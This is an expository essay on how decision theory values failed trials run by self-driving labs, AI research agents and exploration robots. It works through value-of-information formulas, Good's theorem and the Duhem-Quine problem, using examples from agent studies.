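# The value of information from failed experiments run by autonomous systems

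## Exploratory trials and the systems that run them

An exploratory trial is an action that a person or machine takes at least partly to learn something, and whose result nobody knows beforehand. A chemist runs one by trying a new reaction, and a driver runs one by easing one wheel onto soft sand before driving the whole car onto it. People used to choose nearly all such trials themselves, but automated systems now choose a growing share, and some of these systems run thousands of trials in a few months. Many of these trials fail, and whoever pays for them has to work out which failures were worth the money. The methods for this come mainly from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

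Efforts to automate exploratory experiments predate current systems. Lovell, Zauner and Gunn (2011), in *Exploration and Exploitation in an Artificial Experimenter*, described a program that analyses data, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Lovell, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Exploration and Exploitation with Insufficient Resources*, identified two difficulties with this work. A laboratory can run very few of the possible experiments, and some of the results will be wrong because a reagent has decayed or equipment has broken down.

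### Three kinds of system

A self-driving laboratory joins automated equipment to software that picks the next experiment from the results so far. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes one that Smith, Wong and colleagues built from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston. The laboratory worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein using the contents of broken-open cells instead of inside living ones. GPT-5 wrote the recipes. The robots mixed them in 384-well plastic plates, left most of them to react for about 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each well had made. GPT-5 then received the measurements, wrote notebook entries on odd or promising results, and designed the next batch. Human staff mostly prepared and loaded materials. Over six rounds and six months,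 the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes, and the cheapest made protein at $422 a gram, against $698 for the best earlier result. Part of that gain came from improvements the staff made to the cell extract and the DNA.

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human direction. When the research is about AI itself, the experiments are computer programs that the agent runs on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for GPUs. One question was how to detect when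 the data reaching a certain kind of model have drifted away from what the model can handle. The agent given this question considered six approaches, dropped them all after failed experiments within the first fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time writing up and defending a negative result. The original authors graded both agents' papers and rejected them. Among their objections to this one was that a few small failed tests could not support such a sweeping conclusion. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) worked for longer, about ten weeks, and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. It removed each rejected idea from its working code but kept a record of it in the log.

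The third kind is a robot or vehicle that surveys poorly mapped ground. In *Foraging, Prospecting, and Falsification*, Furlong (2018) tested a method for finding underground rock salt on KRex2, a rover with a drill, in Chile's Atacama Desert. The rover began with several maps, each a rival hypothesis about where the salt is. It chose its own drilling sites and favored places where the maps disagreed, because a hole where every map predicts salt cannot show which map is best. The method also tracks the chance that none of the maps is right, so it does not drill only where they disagree.

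### The loop

These systems look very different, but they all repeat the same steps. Each proposes a trial, spends resources to run it, observes the result, updates its model of the world and chooses the next trial.

The updating is easiest to see with the drill. Suppose there are two maps and the robot starts out thinking each equally likely to be right. Those starting probabilities are its *prior*. At a certain spot the first map gives a 90% chance of salt and the second gives 20%. The robot drills and finds none. The first map made that result a 10% chance and the second made it an 80% chance, so the second is now eight times as credible as the first, and the robot should hold probabilities of about 89% and 11%. Those are its *posterior*, the probabilities after it has taken the result into account, and they serve as the prior for the next hole. Had both maps given a 90% chance of salt,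 the empty hole would have left them level. (The numbers are invented. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule.)

For the choosing, the standard idea is *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person who has to live with it, and money will often do as a stand-in. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice rule of a self-driving laboratory in this spirit. Of all the experiments available, pick the one with the highest score on

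expected utility of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where the information term measures how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the system under study, and η, λ and κ are weights. Some robots use a thinner version. The four-legged scout in *Terrain-Aware Autonomous Planetary Exploration for Exteroceptive-Proprioceptive Mapping with Quadruped Scouts* (2026) sets the information it expects around a target against the difficulty of the path there.

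The weak point of such scores is η, the weight given to each unit of information, which someone has to choose. A fact that a large decision depends on then adds no more to the score than an equally surprising fact that nobody will ever use. Formulas for the value of information instead derive that value from the decisions the information might change.

A *budget* limits the money, materials, processor time or hours that a system may use. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, each service checks the agent's balance before doing any work and records the charge afterwards. When the balance reaches zero, even a training run already under way stops. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, allows each run 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of elapsed time, and describes using the GPU-hours well as the main challenge. A system can also handle a budget badly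 by using too little of it. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could check their balances at any time, yet both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent and papers that fell short of their own standard.

An *approval rule* determines whether a proposed trial may run. Smith and colleagues used a program that checked each plate design's layout and controls, whether the reagents were in stock, and whether the robots could dispense the required volumes. They asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because some would not pass. This kind of check tests whether the laboratory can run a plate, not whether the plate is worth running. In two of the six rounds, the team picked at random among the designs that passed, and costs fell in those rounds too.

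A *success criterion* is the standard that someone sets in advance for judging a trial's result. A *failure* is a trial that does not meet it, whatever else comes of the trial. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked research agents which of nine optimizers (procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training) to adopt. A candidate passes if, compared with the current optimizer, training takes no more than 25% longer and the loss (the measure of the model's error) is at least 0.005 lower at step 1,000. Eight of the nine fail, and each failure is useful because it removes a candidate from the list.

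### Two failures, one ledger entry

Suppose a company is about to spend $200,000 on a production line that makes sense only if a cheap ingredient works at high concentration. The company's automated laboratory runs a $500 plate to find out, the plate yields no protein, and the company drops the plan. A week later, the laboratory runs another $500 plate to answer a different question. This plate yields no protein either, because the software that designed it confused two units of volume, a mistake already recorded in the laboratory's log the month before.

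Both plates failed by the definition above, and the accounts record each as $500 spent with no product. Yet one plate stopped the company from wasting $200,000, while the other achieved nothing. They differ in what the company already knew and what it did next, which an ordinary ledger doesn't record. Even the useful plate would have saved nothing if the company had been going to abandon the production line anyway, for example because it lacked cash.

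In the last round of the work by Smith and colleagues, recipes with more than 25 millimolar of potassium phosphate made almost no protein, while recipes with 5 to 10 millimolar made plenty. The failed wells marked the edge of the usable range. On another occasion, GPT-5 made a new mistake, writing code with a faulty conversion from nanolitres to microlitres. Every well on the plate held only glucose and ribose and made no protein, so the team learned nothing about the chemistry. After the recipes on another plate exceeded the permitted volume, the team tightened its approval program so that the same error could not happen again. An error can be useful the first time if it leads to a fix like this, but it is much harder to see the value of repeating it.

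Repeated failures seem to be common. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Au and others of AIDE, an agent that searches a tree of candidate programs. In that study, 46% of search steps hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. In physical laboratories, according to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), systems without an explicit model of what is feasible similarly waste trials on mixtures that separate, gels that set too early and liquids that clog the dispenser.

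A more detailed ledger does not automatically help either. In the optimizer task, it is clear within the first half hour of training that the eight losing candidates cannot pass, so a careful engineer would stop them there and finish in about 4 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all fifty available training runs to the end and reached the right answer after 19 hours, using about $520 worth of GPU time. (The GPUs were simulated and replayed recorded runs at their original pace, so this money was not actually spent.) The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, which is efficient by the usual measure, the share of time that processors spend working. But most of the work was on candidates whose outcome was already clear from the results available to the agent.

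### Three questions

People who look back at a failed trial tend to ask whether it was "worth it". That can mean at least three things.

Whether a trial was worth running depends on what the company knew before it saw the result. Suppose the company with the $500 plate thought there was a 10% chance that the ingredient would not work, in which case it would lose the whole $200,000. A reliable test would then save it $20,000 on average, far more than the $500 the plate cost. The test was worth running even if the ingredient turns out to work and the company builds exactly what it would have built without the test.

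Once the result is in, the value of a failure is how much better the company can now do than it would have done without that result. For this plate, the failure was worth $200,000 before the cost of the test, and a success would have been worth nothing beyond reassurance. Often the success would be valuable and the failure worth little. Near the end of one run, Kirgis and colleagues' agent had a finished paper that it did not rate as good enough, and it spent nine hours on three GPUs trying a new method. The method failed decisively. The agent logged the result and stopped, so the failure changed almost nothing within that project, but trying the method could still have been sensible because it might have worked.

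A failed trial can also be informative without being worth the loss it causes. Liu, Caporale and colleagues (2026), in *Scout-Rover cooperation*, drove a wheeled rover by remote control across the dunes of White Sands in New Mexico. On a straight course, it reached its first target but got stuck before the second. A light walking robot had measured the strength of the sand with each footstep, and the same rover got through on a route planned from that map. The failed run gave the researchers a useful comparison. On Mars, getting stuck would show exactly where the sand is too soft, but it would also end the mission, and a scout could have found out the same thing in a few steps.

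Whether the decision to run a trial was good depends on what whoever made it knew or could easily have looked up. A team may estimate the odds honestly, find the trial well worth running, and still have decided badly because a colleague's log already held the answer or a test using a tenth of the resources would have settled the matter. A good decision can also end in a loss, as it did with the University of Gothenburg's unmanned submarine Ran. Ran once travelled about 1,000 kilometres over 27 days beneath an Antarctic ice shelf and brought back the first detailed maps of such a shelf's underside, the National Oceanography Centre (2024) reported. Its operators knew that conditions under a glacier are often completely unknown, so they built up each mission in stages, starting outside the ice and near the sea floor, according to *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic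 Glacier* (2024). In early 2024, on the last planned dive of an expedition, Ran did not return to the meeting point. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration searched with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones, but found nothing.

Losing the vehicle meant losing the data from that dive and most of the evidence of what went wrong, so the failure itself was worth very little. The dive could still have been a good decision, depending on the odds of losing the vehicle as they looked that morning and the value of the measurements it was sent to get. Confusing the value of a failure with the quality of the decision leads to errors in both directions. Someone who judges decisions by their outcomes will punish good bets that happened to lose, while someone who points to the lesson of each failure can excuse nearly any trial, since almost every failure teaches somebody something. The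 University of Gothenburg is buying a second submarine, Ran II, due for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027, according to its *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

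## What a trial is worth before its result, and what a failure is worth after it

For the company with the $500 plate, the test was worth $20,000 on average beforehand, and its failure was worth $200,000 afterwards. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) gave formulas for both values and showed that a test's value beforehand is an average of its value afterwards over all possible results.

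### The two formulas

Suppose a company must choose one of several actions, and how well each turns out depends on something it does not know. Without a trial, it takes the action with the highest expected utility under its prior. Call that action a0. If it runs a trial first and sees a result y, it works out the expected utility of every action again, using its posterior, and takes the best one. The value of the result is the gain from being able to switch:

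V(y) = max over a of E[u(a) | y] − E[u(a0) | y]

Here u(a) is the utility of action a, E is the expected value, and "| y" means "given the result y". The first term is the highest expected utility the company can now achieve. The second is the expected utility of its old plan, judged by what it knows now rather than what it believed when it made the plan. Raiffa and Schlaifer call V(y) the conditional value of sample information.

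Before the trial, the company cannot know which result it will get, but it can work out V(y) for each possible result and weight each by its probability P(y):

value of the trial = sum over y of P(y) × V(y)

This is the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the expected cost of the trial leaves what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling, and the trial is worth running if that is above zero. (The subtraction requires costs and benefits to be in the same units and simply to add up.)

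V(y) is never negative, because the company can always stick with a0. It is zero whenever a0 is still the best choice, however much the company has learned.

### The same trial at two priors

Take a factory with a known process worth 50. A new process is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it does not. The factory can run a trial of the new process, which succeeds with probability 0.9 if the process works and 0.2 if it does not. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be thousands of dollars.)

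If the prior probability that the new process works is 0.4, its expected value is 40, so without a trial the factory keeps the known process. The trial will succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and a success raises the probability that the new process works to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Its expected value is then 75, so the factory switches and gains 25. A failure lowers the probability to about 0.08, so the factory keeps the known process, as it would have without the trial, and gains nothing. The trial is therefore worth 0.48 × 25 = 12, and all of that value comes from the chance of success.

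With a prior of 0.6, the new process has an expected value of 60, so the factory plans to adopt it. A success would not change that plan. A failure, which has probability 0.38, would lower the chance that the process works to about 0.16 and its expected value to about 16. The factory would then return to the known process, worth 50, so the failure is worth the difference, about 34. Before its result is known, the trial is worth 0.38 × 34.2, or about 13.

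| | Prior 0.4 | Prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without a trial | Known process (50) | New process (60) |
| Probability of success | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Value of a success | 25 | 0 |
| Probability of failure | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Value of a failure | 0 | 34 |
| Value of the trial | 12 | 13 |
| Value of perfect information | 20 | 20 |

The equipment, the result and the cost are the same in both columns, but the failure is worth nothing in one and 34 in the other because the factory had different plans before the trial. Valuing a failure afterwards therefore requires a record of the plan from before the trial, since people tend to misremember what they were about to do once they know how things turned out.

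A failure can be valuable even when it is bad news. At a prior of 0.6, a failed trial lowers the factory's expected payoff from 60 to 50. The failure is still worth 34, because it reveals that the new process was a poor bet, and the factory would otherwise have gone ahead with it.

The 34 is also an average across failures. Of the 38 failures expected in 100 such trials, 32 would come from processes that do not work, and each would save the factory 50. The other 6 would come from processes that do work, and each would cost the factory 50, because it would give up a process worth 100 for an alternative worth 50. The factory would probably never discover the mistake. Across all 100 trials, it would save 1,600 and lose 300, a net gain of 13 per trial.

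The trial is worth most, 17.5, at a prior of 0.5, where the factory has no preference between the two processes. Its value is zero at priors below about 0.18 or above about 0.89, because neither result would change the factory's choice.

The formulas cover only the decisions included in them. At a prior of 0.4, a failure does not change the choice of process. But suppose the factory had already scheduled a second trial of the same kind, at a cost of 5. After the first failure, even a success in the second trial could not change the plan, so the factory can cancel it, and the first failure is worth 5. When the same choice comes up many times, a failure can also improve later choices, a problem covered by the theory of exploration and exploitation.

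### Perfect information as a ceiling

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, described how to find the most that any trial could be worth in his 1966 article *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee, and asked what the highest fee worth paying would be.

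At a prior of 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the clairvoyant will tell the factory the new process works, and the factory will then earn 100. Otherwise it will earn 50 from the known process. That averages 70, compared with 50 without the clairvoyant, so the clairvoyant is worth 20. At a prior of 0.6, the factory averages 80 with the clairvoyant and 60 without, so the clairvoyant is again worth 20. At either prior, no trial that bears only on whether the new process works can be worth more than 20. If a supplier offers such a trial for 25, the factory can refuse without asking how accurate it is.

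Howard compared the clairvoyant to the ideal engine of thermodynamics, which nobody can build but engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it.

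The rival's bid has only twice the range of the company's cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether to win the contract and can bid just below it, while knowing its own cost mostly lets it adjust its bid a little. Howard advised the company not to hire cost accountants to estimate its cost unless they charge well under 1/96. A laboratory can waste money for the same reason if it follows the natural instinct to reduce the largest or most obvious uncertainty.

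Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Valuing the trials in a program one at a time and adding the results is therefore unsafe. Two failures can be worth something together even when neither is worth anything alone. If the factory's prior is 0.95, a single failed trial leaves a 70% chance that the new process works, and the factory keeps its plan. A second failure lowers the chance to 23% if the two trials do not share a fault. The factory then changes its plan, which is worth 27.

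### Bits and decisions

Claude Shannon's information theory offers another way to measure how informative a result is. The surprise of a result with probability P is log2(1/P) bits, so a result with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of one in eight carries three. The expected information of a trial is the average number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the question. Some self-driving laboratories include this quantity in their scores.

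Howard objected to measuring information in bits because bits depend only on probabilities. If a person is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, the two events carry the same number of bits. He argued that a measure that ignores consequences cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

In the factory example, a result's surprise and its value can differ widely. At a prior of 0.95, a failed trial has a probability of only 0.135, so it carries about 2.9 bits of surprise, but it is worth nothing because the new process still looks better than the known one. At a prior of 0.6, a failure carries about 1.4 bits and is worth 34. The two measures still differ when averaged over both results. At a prior of 0.15, the trial supplies about 0.20 bits of expected information and has no value, while at 0.4 it supplies 0.38 bits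 and is worth 12. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand would multiply the trial's value by a thousand and leave the bits unchanged.

Measuring information in bits is practical because it doesn't require anyone to list the decisions a result will affect or assign values to the outcomes. In basic research people often cannot do either, since those decisions may be decades away and belong to someone else. Expected information is then a reasonable stand-in, though a system rewarded for surprise may seek out surprising results that are not useful.

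### When one trial beats another for everyone

The value of a trial depends on the prior and the payoffs, so two people can rank the same pair of trials differently. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed when such disagreement is impossible. Trial B is a *garbling* of trial A if someone could produce B's results by randomly scrambling A's, without knowing anything more about the world. Everyone who maximizes expected utility then does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior and payoffs. Blackwell also proved that if B is not a garbling of A, B is the better trial for some decision.

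Suppose a faulty recorder replaces a quarter of the factory's trial results with coin tosses. A working process then passes with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't work passes with probability 0.275. Nobody should prefer this trial to the original at the same price.

Most pairs of trials have no such ranking. A stricter trial might pass half of the processes that work and none that do not. At a prior of 0.4 it is worth 10, less than the original trial's 12. At a prior of 0.15 it is worth 3.75, while the original is worth nothing. The stricter trial suits a factory that doubts the new process and would switch only on very strong evidence. Failing it is weak evidence against a process, since half of the processes that work also fail. A laboratory therefore cannot choose the "most informative" trial before considering the decision it will inform, unless Blackwell's condition holds.

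### Good's theorem

Since V(y) is never negative, a trial that costs nothing can never make the factory worse off in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof of this in a 1967 note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem Good was answering, which is why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on little is already correct given that evidence. Several people had reached much the same answer before Good. Torsell shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published decades after his death, proved that free knowledge is worth acquiring in expectation.

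The proof compares two averages. Let the possible results be E1, E2 and so on. Someone who acts without looking must choose a single action for all of them, and gets

max over a of [sum over k of P(Ek) × E[u(a) | Ek]]

Someone who looks first can choose a separate action for each result, and gets

sum over k of P(Ek) × [max over a of E[u(a) | Ek]]

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because a person who sees the result can still choose the same action every time and get the first amount. They would switch actions only to do better. The two amounts are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

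Good also treated consulting one's own records as an observation, so his argument covers reading old notes as well as running new trials, provided the reading takes almost no time or effort.

The conclusion sounds like a license to run every trial. It depends on several premises, though, and each of them can fail.

**Looking is rarely free.** Gathering and processing evidence takes time and energy even when nobody charges for it (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019). At a prior of 0.4, the factory's trial is worth running at a price of 5 but not at 15. This exception matters most in practice, and it needs no new theory because the net gain already subtracts the cost.

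Good's theorem assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the payoffs. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so she would pick the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. She does better to choose without reading the summary. A physical trial can do similar damage when it uses up the last of a rare sample or when a rover churns up the only firm path to its target. The theorem still holds if such damage is counted against the trial's value, but someone has to remember to count it.

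**Nobody else responds to the looking.** A mining company that drills test holes may show its competitors where to buy land. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has a stranger case. A man must take either a black box or a white box, and he may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she foresaw that he would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she foresaw that he would not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. He thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, he takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he looks, he concludes that she foresaw it and takes the black box, which was worth only 50 cents by the odds he held beforehand. The weather has nothing to do with either box. (The calculation uses causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what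 it brings about.)

Good assumed that whoever sees the result updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. Suppose instead that the factory's software treats any failed trial as proof that a process does not work. At a prior of 0.95, it would abandon the new process after a failure, even though the process still has a 70% chance of working. The free trial then has an expected value of −2.75, and the factory would do better without it. The overconfident negative paper in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that research agents could make the same mistake.

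Good also assumed that people learn the result for certain, but his theorem holds without that assumption. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved it for someone who only becomes more or less confident that a result occurred, as a technician might after a blurred reading.

**Expected utility is the right standard.** The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rival theory that lets a cautious person give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The theory starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's utility.

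With this second function and a prior of 0.4, the factory can get a certain 50 from the known process. If it runs the free trial and the trial succeeds, the new process will look better, at 100 × 0.75² = 56, and the factory will switch. Before the trial, this plan has a 0.36 probability of bringing 100, a 0.52 probability of bringing 50 and a 0.12 probability of bringing 0. Its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.88² + 50 × 0.36², or about 45. Since that is less than 50, the factory should turn down the free trial to avoid the 12% chance that a misleading success leaves it with nothing. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) concludes more generally that looking for more evidence is a mistake when the gains from accurate evidence do not offset the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that, if this kind of caution is rational,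 avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

One can read this as a reason to refuse free trials or as an objection to the theory. It hardly matters for a company that runs thousands of small trials, because its gains and losses average out and it has little reason to be so cautious about any one of them. It matters more for a single vehicle under an ice shelf.

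**Probabilities are exact numbers.** People often have only a range of probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to such cases under the plausible existing rules for choosing with imprecise beliefs. Suppose the factory is confident, from a long record, that the new process has a 60% chance of working. It can take a free reading from a sensor that is always right if wired correctly and always wrong if wired backwards, but nobody can put any probability on which way it is wired. After either reading, "pass" or "fail", the chance that the process works could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the wiring. A cautious factory that judges each action by its lowest expected value would adopt the new process, worth 60, without the reading, but would keep the known process, worth 50, after either reading.

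If the factory could commit beforehand to ignoring the sensor, it would lose nothing. Bradley and Steele therefore note that much depends on how a theory handles sequential decisions, and that their own approach to these is open to dispute.

### Measuring the value of experiments

In the real world nobody can observe V(y), because the factory picks one process and never sees what the other would have earned. A simulation can run both, and *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure how much experiments improve AI agents' decisions.

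In each of their simulated markets, a large wave of selling is about to set off a crash. The agent must choose between two remedies. One makes a trader who has bought heavily with borrowed money sell half of those holdings before the crash. The other places a standing offer to buy, which supports the price. Which works better depends on what would make the crash worse in that market, such as forced selling by the indebted trader or dealers withdrawing their offers. Before choosing, some agents could query a laboratory copy of the market up to eight times. The simulator then ran both remedies on a separate copy with fresh random events. Each remedy's score combined how far and how long the price fell with the cost of the remedy, and the agent's *regret* was the gap in score between the remedy it chose and the better one.

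A trial's value equals the amount by which it reduces expected regret. At a prior of 0.4, the factory that acts without a trial has an expected regret of 20, since there is a 40% chance that it misses a gain of 50. That 20 is also the value of perfect information. The trial reduces expected regret to 8, so its value is 12.

The main test used 24 newly generated markets, each in two versions, for a total of 48 decisions under each condition. Luna, one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the team tested, had a mean regret of 8.878 without experiments and 3.785 with them. The reduction was 5.092, with a 95% interval from 1.028 to 9.507. Perfect choices would have reduced Luna's regret to zero, so the experiments achieved about 57% of the possible gain, a similar share to the factory trial's 12 out of 20.

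The evidence is weaker than the headline difference makes it seem. Luna did better with experiments in 13 markets, worse in 7 and the same in 4. A stricter test that Lu and colleagues added afterwards gave a two-sided p-value of 0.075, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold. Correct choices rose only from 30 to 37 out of 48, and most of the case rests on Luna avoiding expensive mistakes. Weighing mistakes by their cost is the right way to value information, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal remedies costs almost nothing.

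The team also gave Luna a placebo, a tool that looked the same but always returned one fixed report from a different market with the measured effects set to zero. Mean regret with the placebo was 6.509, between the other two figures, and the data were not enough to establish that real experiments did better than the placebo. Some of the gain may have come from seeing what a crash generally looks like, or from the extra steps of using a tool. Judging by the intervals, I think real experiments probably helped, but 24 markets are too few to say by how much.

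Technical failures left the planned comparisons for the other two versions incomplete, with only 20 of 48 pairs finished for Sol and 16 for Terra. Most of Terra's failures came when it had tools to use, so the surviving pairs are not a fair sample, and Lu and colleagues decline to draw a result from them. In an earlier exploratory study, on markets the team had already examined, mean regret fell for all four models tested, and the intervals excluded zero for all but Luna.

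The exploratory study also hints at how much information the agents left unused. A simple program that received the full laboratory scores for both remedies and picked the higher-scoring one chose correctly in 46 of 48 cases, with a mean regret of 0.59, compared with Luna's 4.55 on the same markets. The program had more information, because Luna received only summaries, but the laboratory results clearly contained most of what a good decision required.

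All these figures exclude costs. Luna made between four and five queries per decision on average, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure the cost of those queries or of running the model. The scores are also in the simulator's own units, which nobody has converted into money, so the net gain from the experiments is unknown.

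## Which failures carry information

A failure can improve a decision only if it first changes what someone believes, and many failures give no reason to change anything. How far a failure should move belief in a hypothesis depends on its *likelihood ratio*:

L = P(failure | hypothesis true) / P(failure | hypothesis false)

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a failure equal the odds before it multiplied by L, which is the probability of the failure if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A failure is informative unless L is 1, in which case the odds don't change.

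The factory's new process has an estimated 60% chance of working, which is odds of 1.5. Suppose the heater used in the trial is so erratic that a working process fails 95% of the time and a bad one fails 99% of the time. L, the ratio of these two failure rates, is then 0.96, and a failure lowers the probability only from 60% to 59%. With a reliable heater, a working process might fail just 1% of the time and a bad one still 99%. L is then about 0.01, and a failure lowers the probability from 60% to 1.5%, which almost refutes the hypothesis that the process works.

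A bad process fails 99% of the time with either heater. Because failure is nearly always expected when an idea is wrong, how much a failure tells us depends on how surprising it would be if the idea were right. Nobody can estimate that without knowing how well the trial works.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only if the failure was less probable under that hypothesis than under the competing explanations. One competing explanation may be a faulty heater, for which L is above 1. The failure can then be strong evidence of a faulty heater while providing no information about the factory's process.

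### What went wrong

Trials fail for at least six reasons, and most of them have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true.

| What went wrong | How far to lower belief in the hypothesis | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis was false | A long way, if the test was sound | Drop or revise it |
| The method could not test it | Not at all | Design another test |
| Code or equipment broke | Not at all, once the fault is known | Repair and rerun |
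| The measurement was invalid | Not at all | Measure again |
| The sample was too small | A little | Collect more data if the decision needs it |
| The failure was already known | No further | Look in the records first |

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, contains real cases of several of these. It describes 153 runs by research agents built on 18 models. Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access and one task, to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro first tested four update rules in a simulation that took little compute. To pass, a rule had to produce a matrix with sixteen independent directions, but the simulated data had only eight, so every rule was bound to fail and L was exactly 1. The agent noticed and changed the target. Its next version rescaled the matrices, which erased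 the quantity it was measuring. The agent then gave the approach a lower priority, although two of its candidate rules had never run.

Kimi K3 handled a broken implementation better. Its version of an optimizer called SOAP gave a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual method. The agent built a small problem that any sound optimizer should solve and ran its SOAP on it. SOAP barely made progress there either, because its updates pointed almost at right angles to the correct direction. After a repair, the loss fell to 3.57, which was still worse than 3.31, so the agent rejected SOAP. The first loss reflected a bug, so only the second was evidence about SOAP, at least as the agent had set it up.

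Agents often draw conclusions from a failed run without first fixing what caused the failure. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI assistants, describes an agent that concluded its method "doesn't scale" after its program ran out of memory. The program had been building a large matrix that it did not need. With the matrix replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

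For small samples, the likelihood ratio has a standard form. The *power* of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there, so

L = (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an agent is 60% confident in an idea and tests it with an experiment that has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the experiment has 80% power, the likelihood ratio L for a failure is 0.21, and a failure lowers the agent's confidence to 24%. With 20% power, L is 0.84, and confidence falls only to 56%. An agent that drops an idea after one noisy run has usually run a low-power experiment.

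A failed experiment can be more informative when the agent knows how much results vary by chance. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between training runs. In 62 of roughly 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned that two training runs with the same seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) still differ a little, but far less than runs with different seeds. In 42 agent runs, the agent also worked this out. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences on the same budget. The agents that measured the variation tended to rank near the top of the results, though stronger models may be better both at measuring it and at the task.

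Badly designed experiments can also succeed. The 45 failure patterns in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) include experiments that do not test the stated hypothesis and experiments that are guaranteed to succeed. A guaranteed success also has a likelihood ratio of 1, and nobody investigates it because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

The table assumes that someone knows what went wrong, but usually they see only a bad number. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a flat learning curve can come from a weak hypothesis, an evaluation that measures the wrong thing, or a defect in the code, and that research agents tend to settle on a single guess about the cause.

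The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general problem more than a century ago. Every prediction follows from a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of the theory. When the prediction fails, Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist learns that at least one of these is wrong but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem because W. V. Quine later extended the argument from physics to knowledge in general.

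One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarized light. Franz Neumann had held that the vibrations in such light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that, if so, two crossing beams should produce light and dark bands in a certain arrangement. No bands appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the experiment if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

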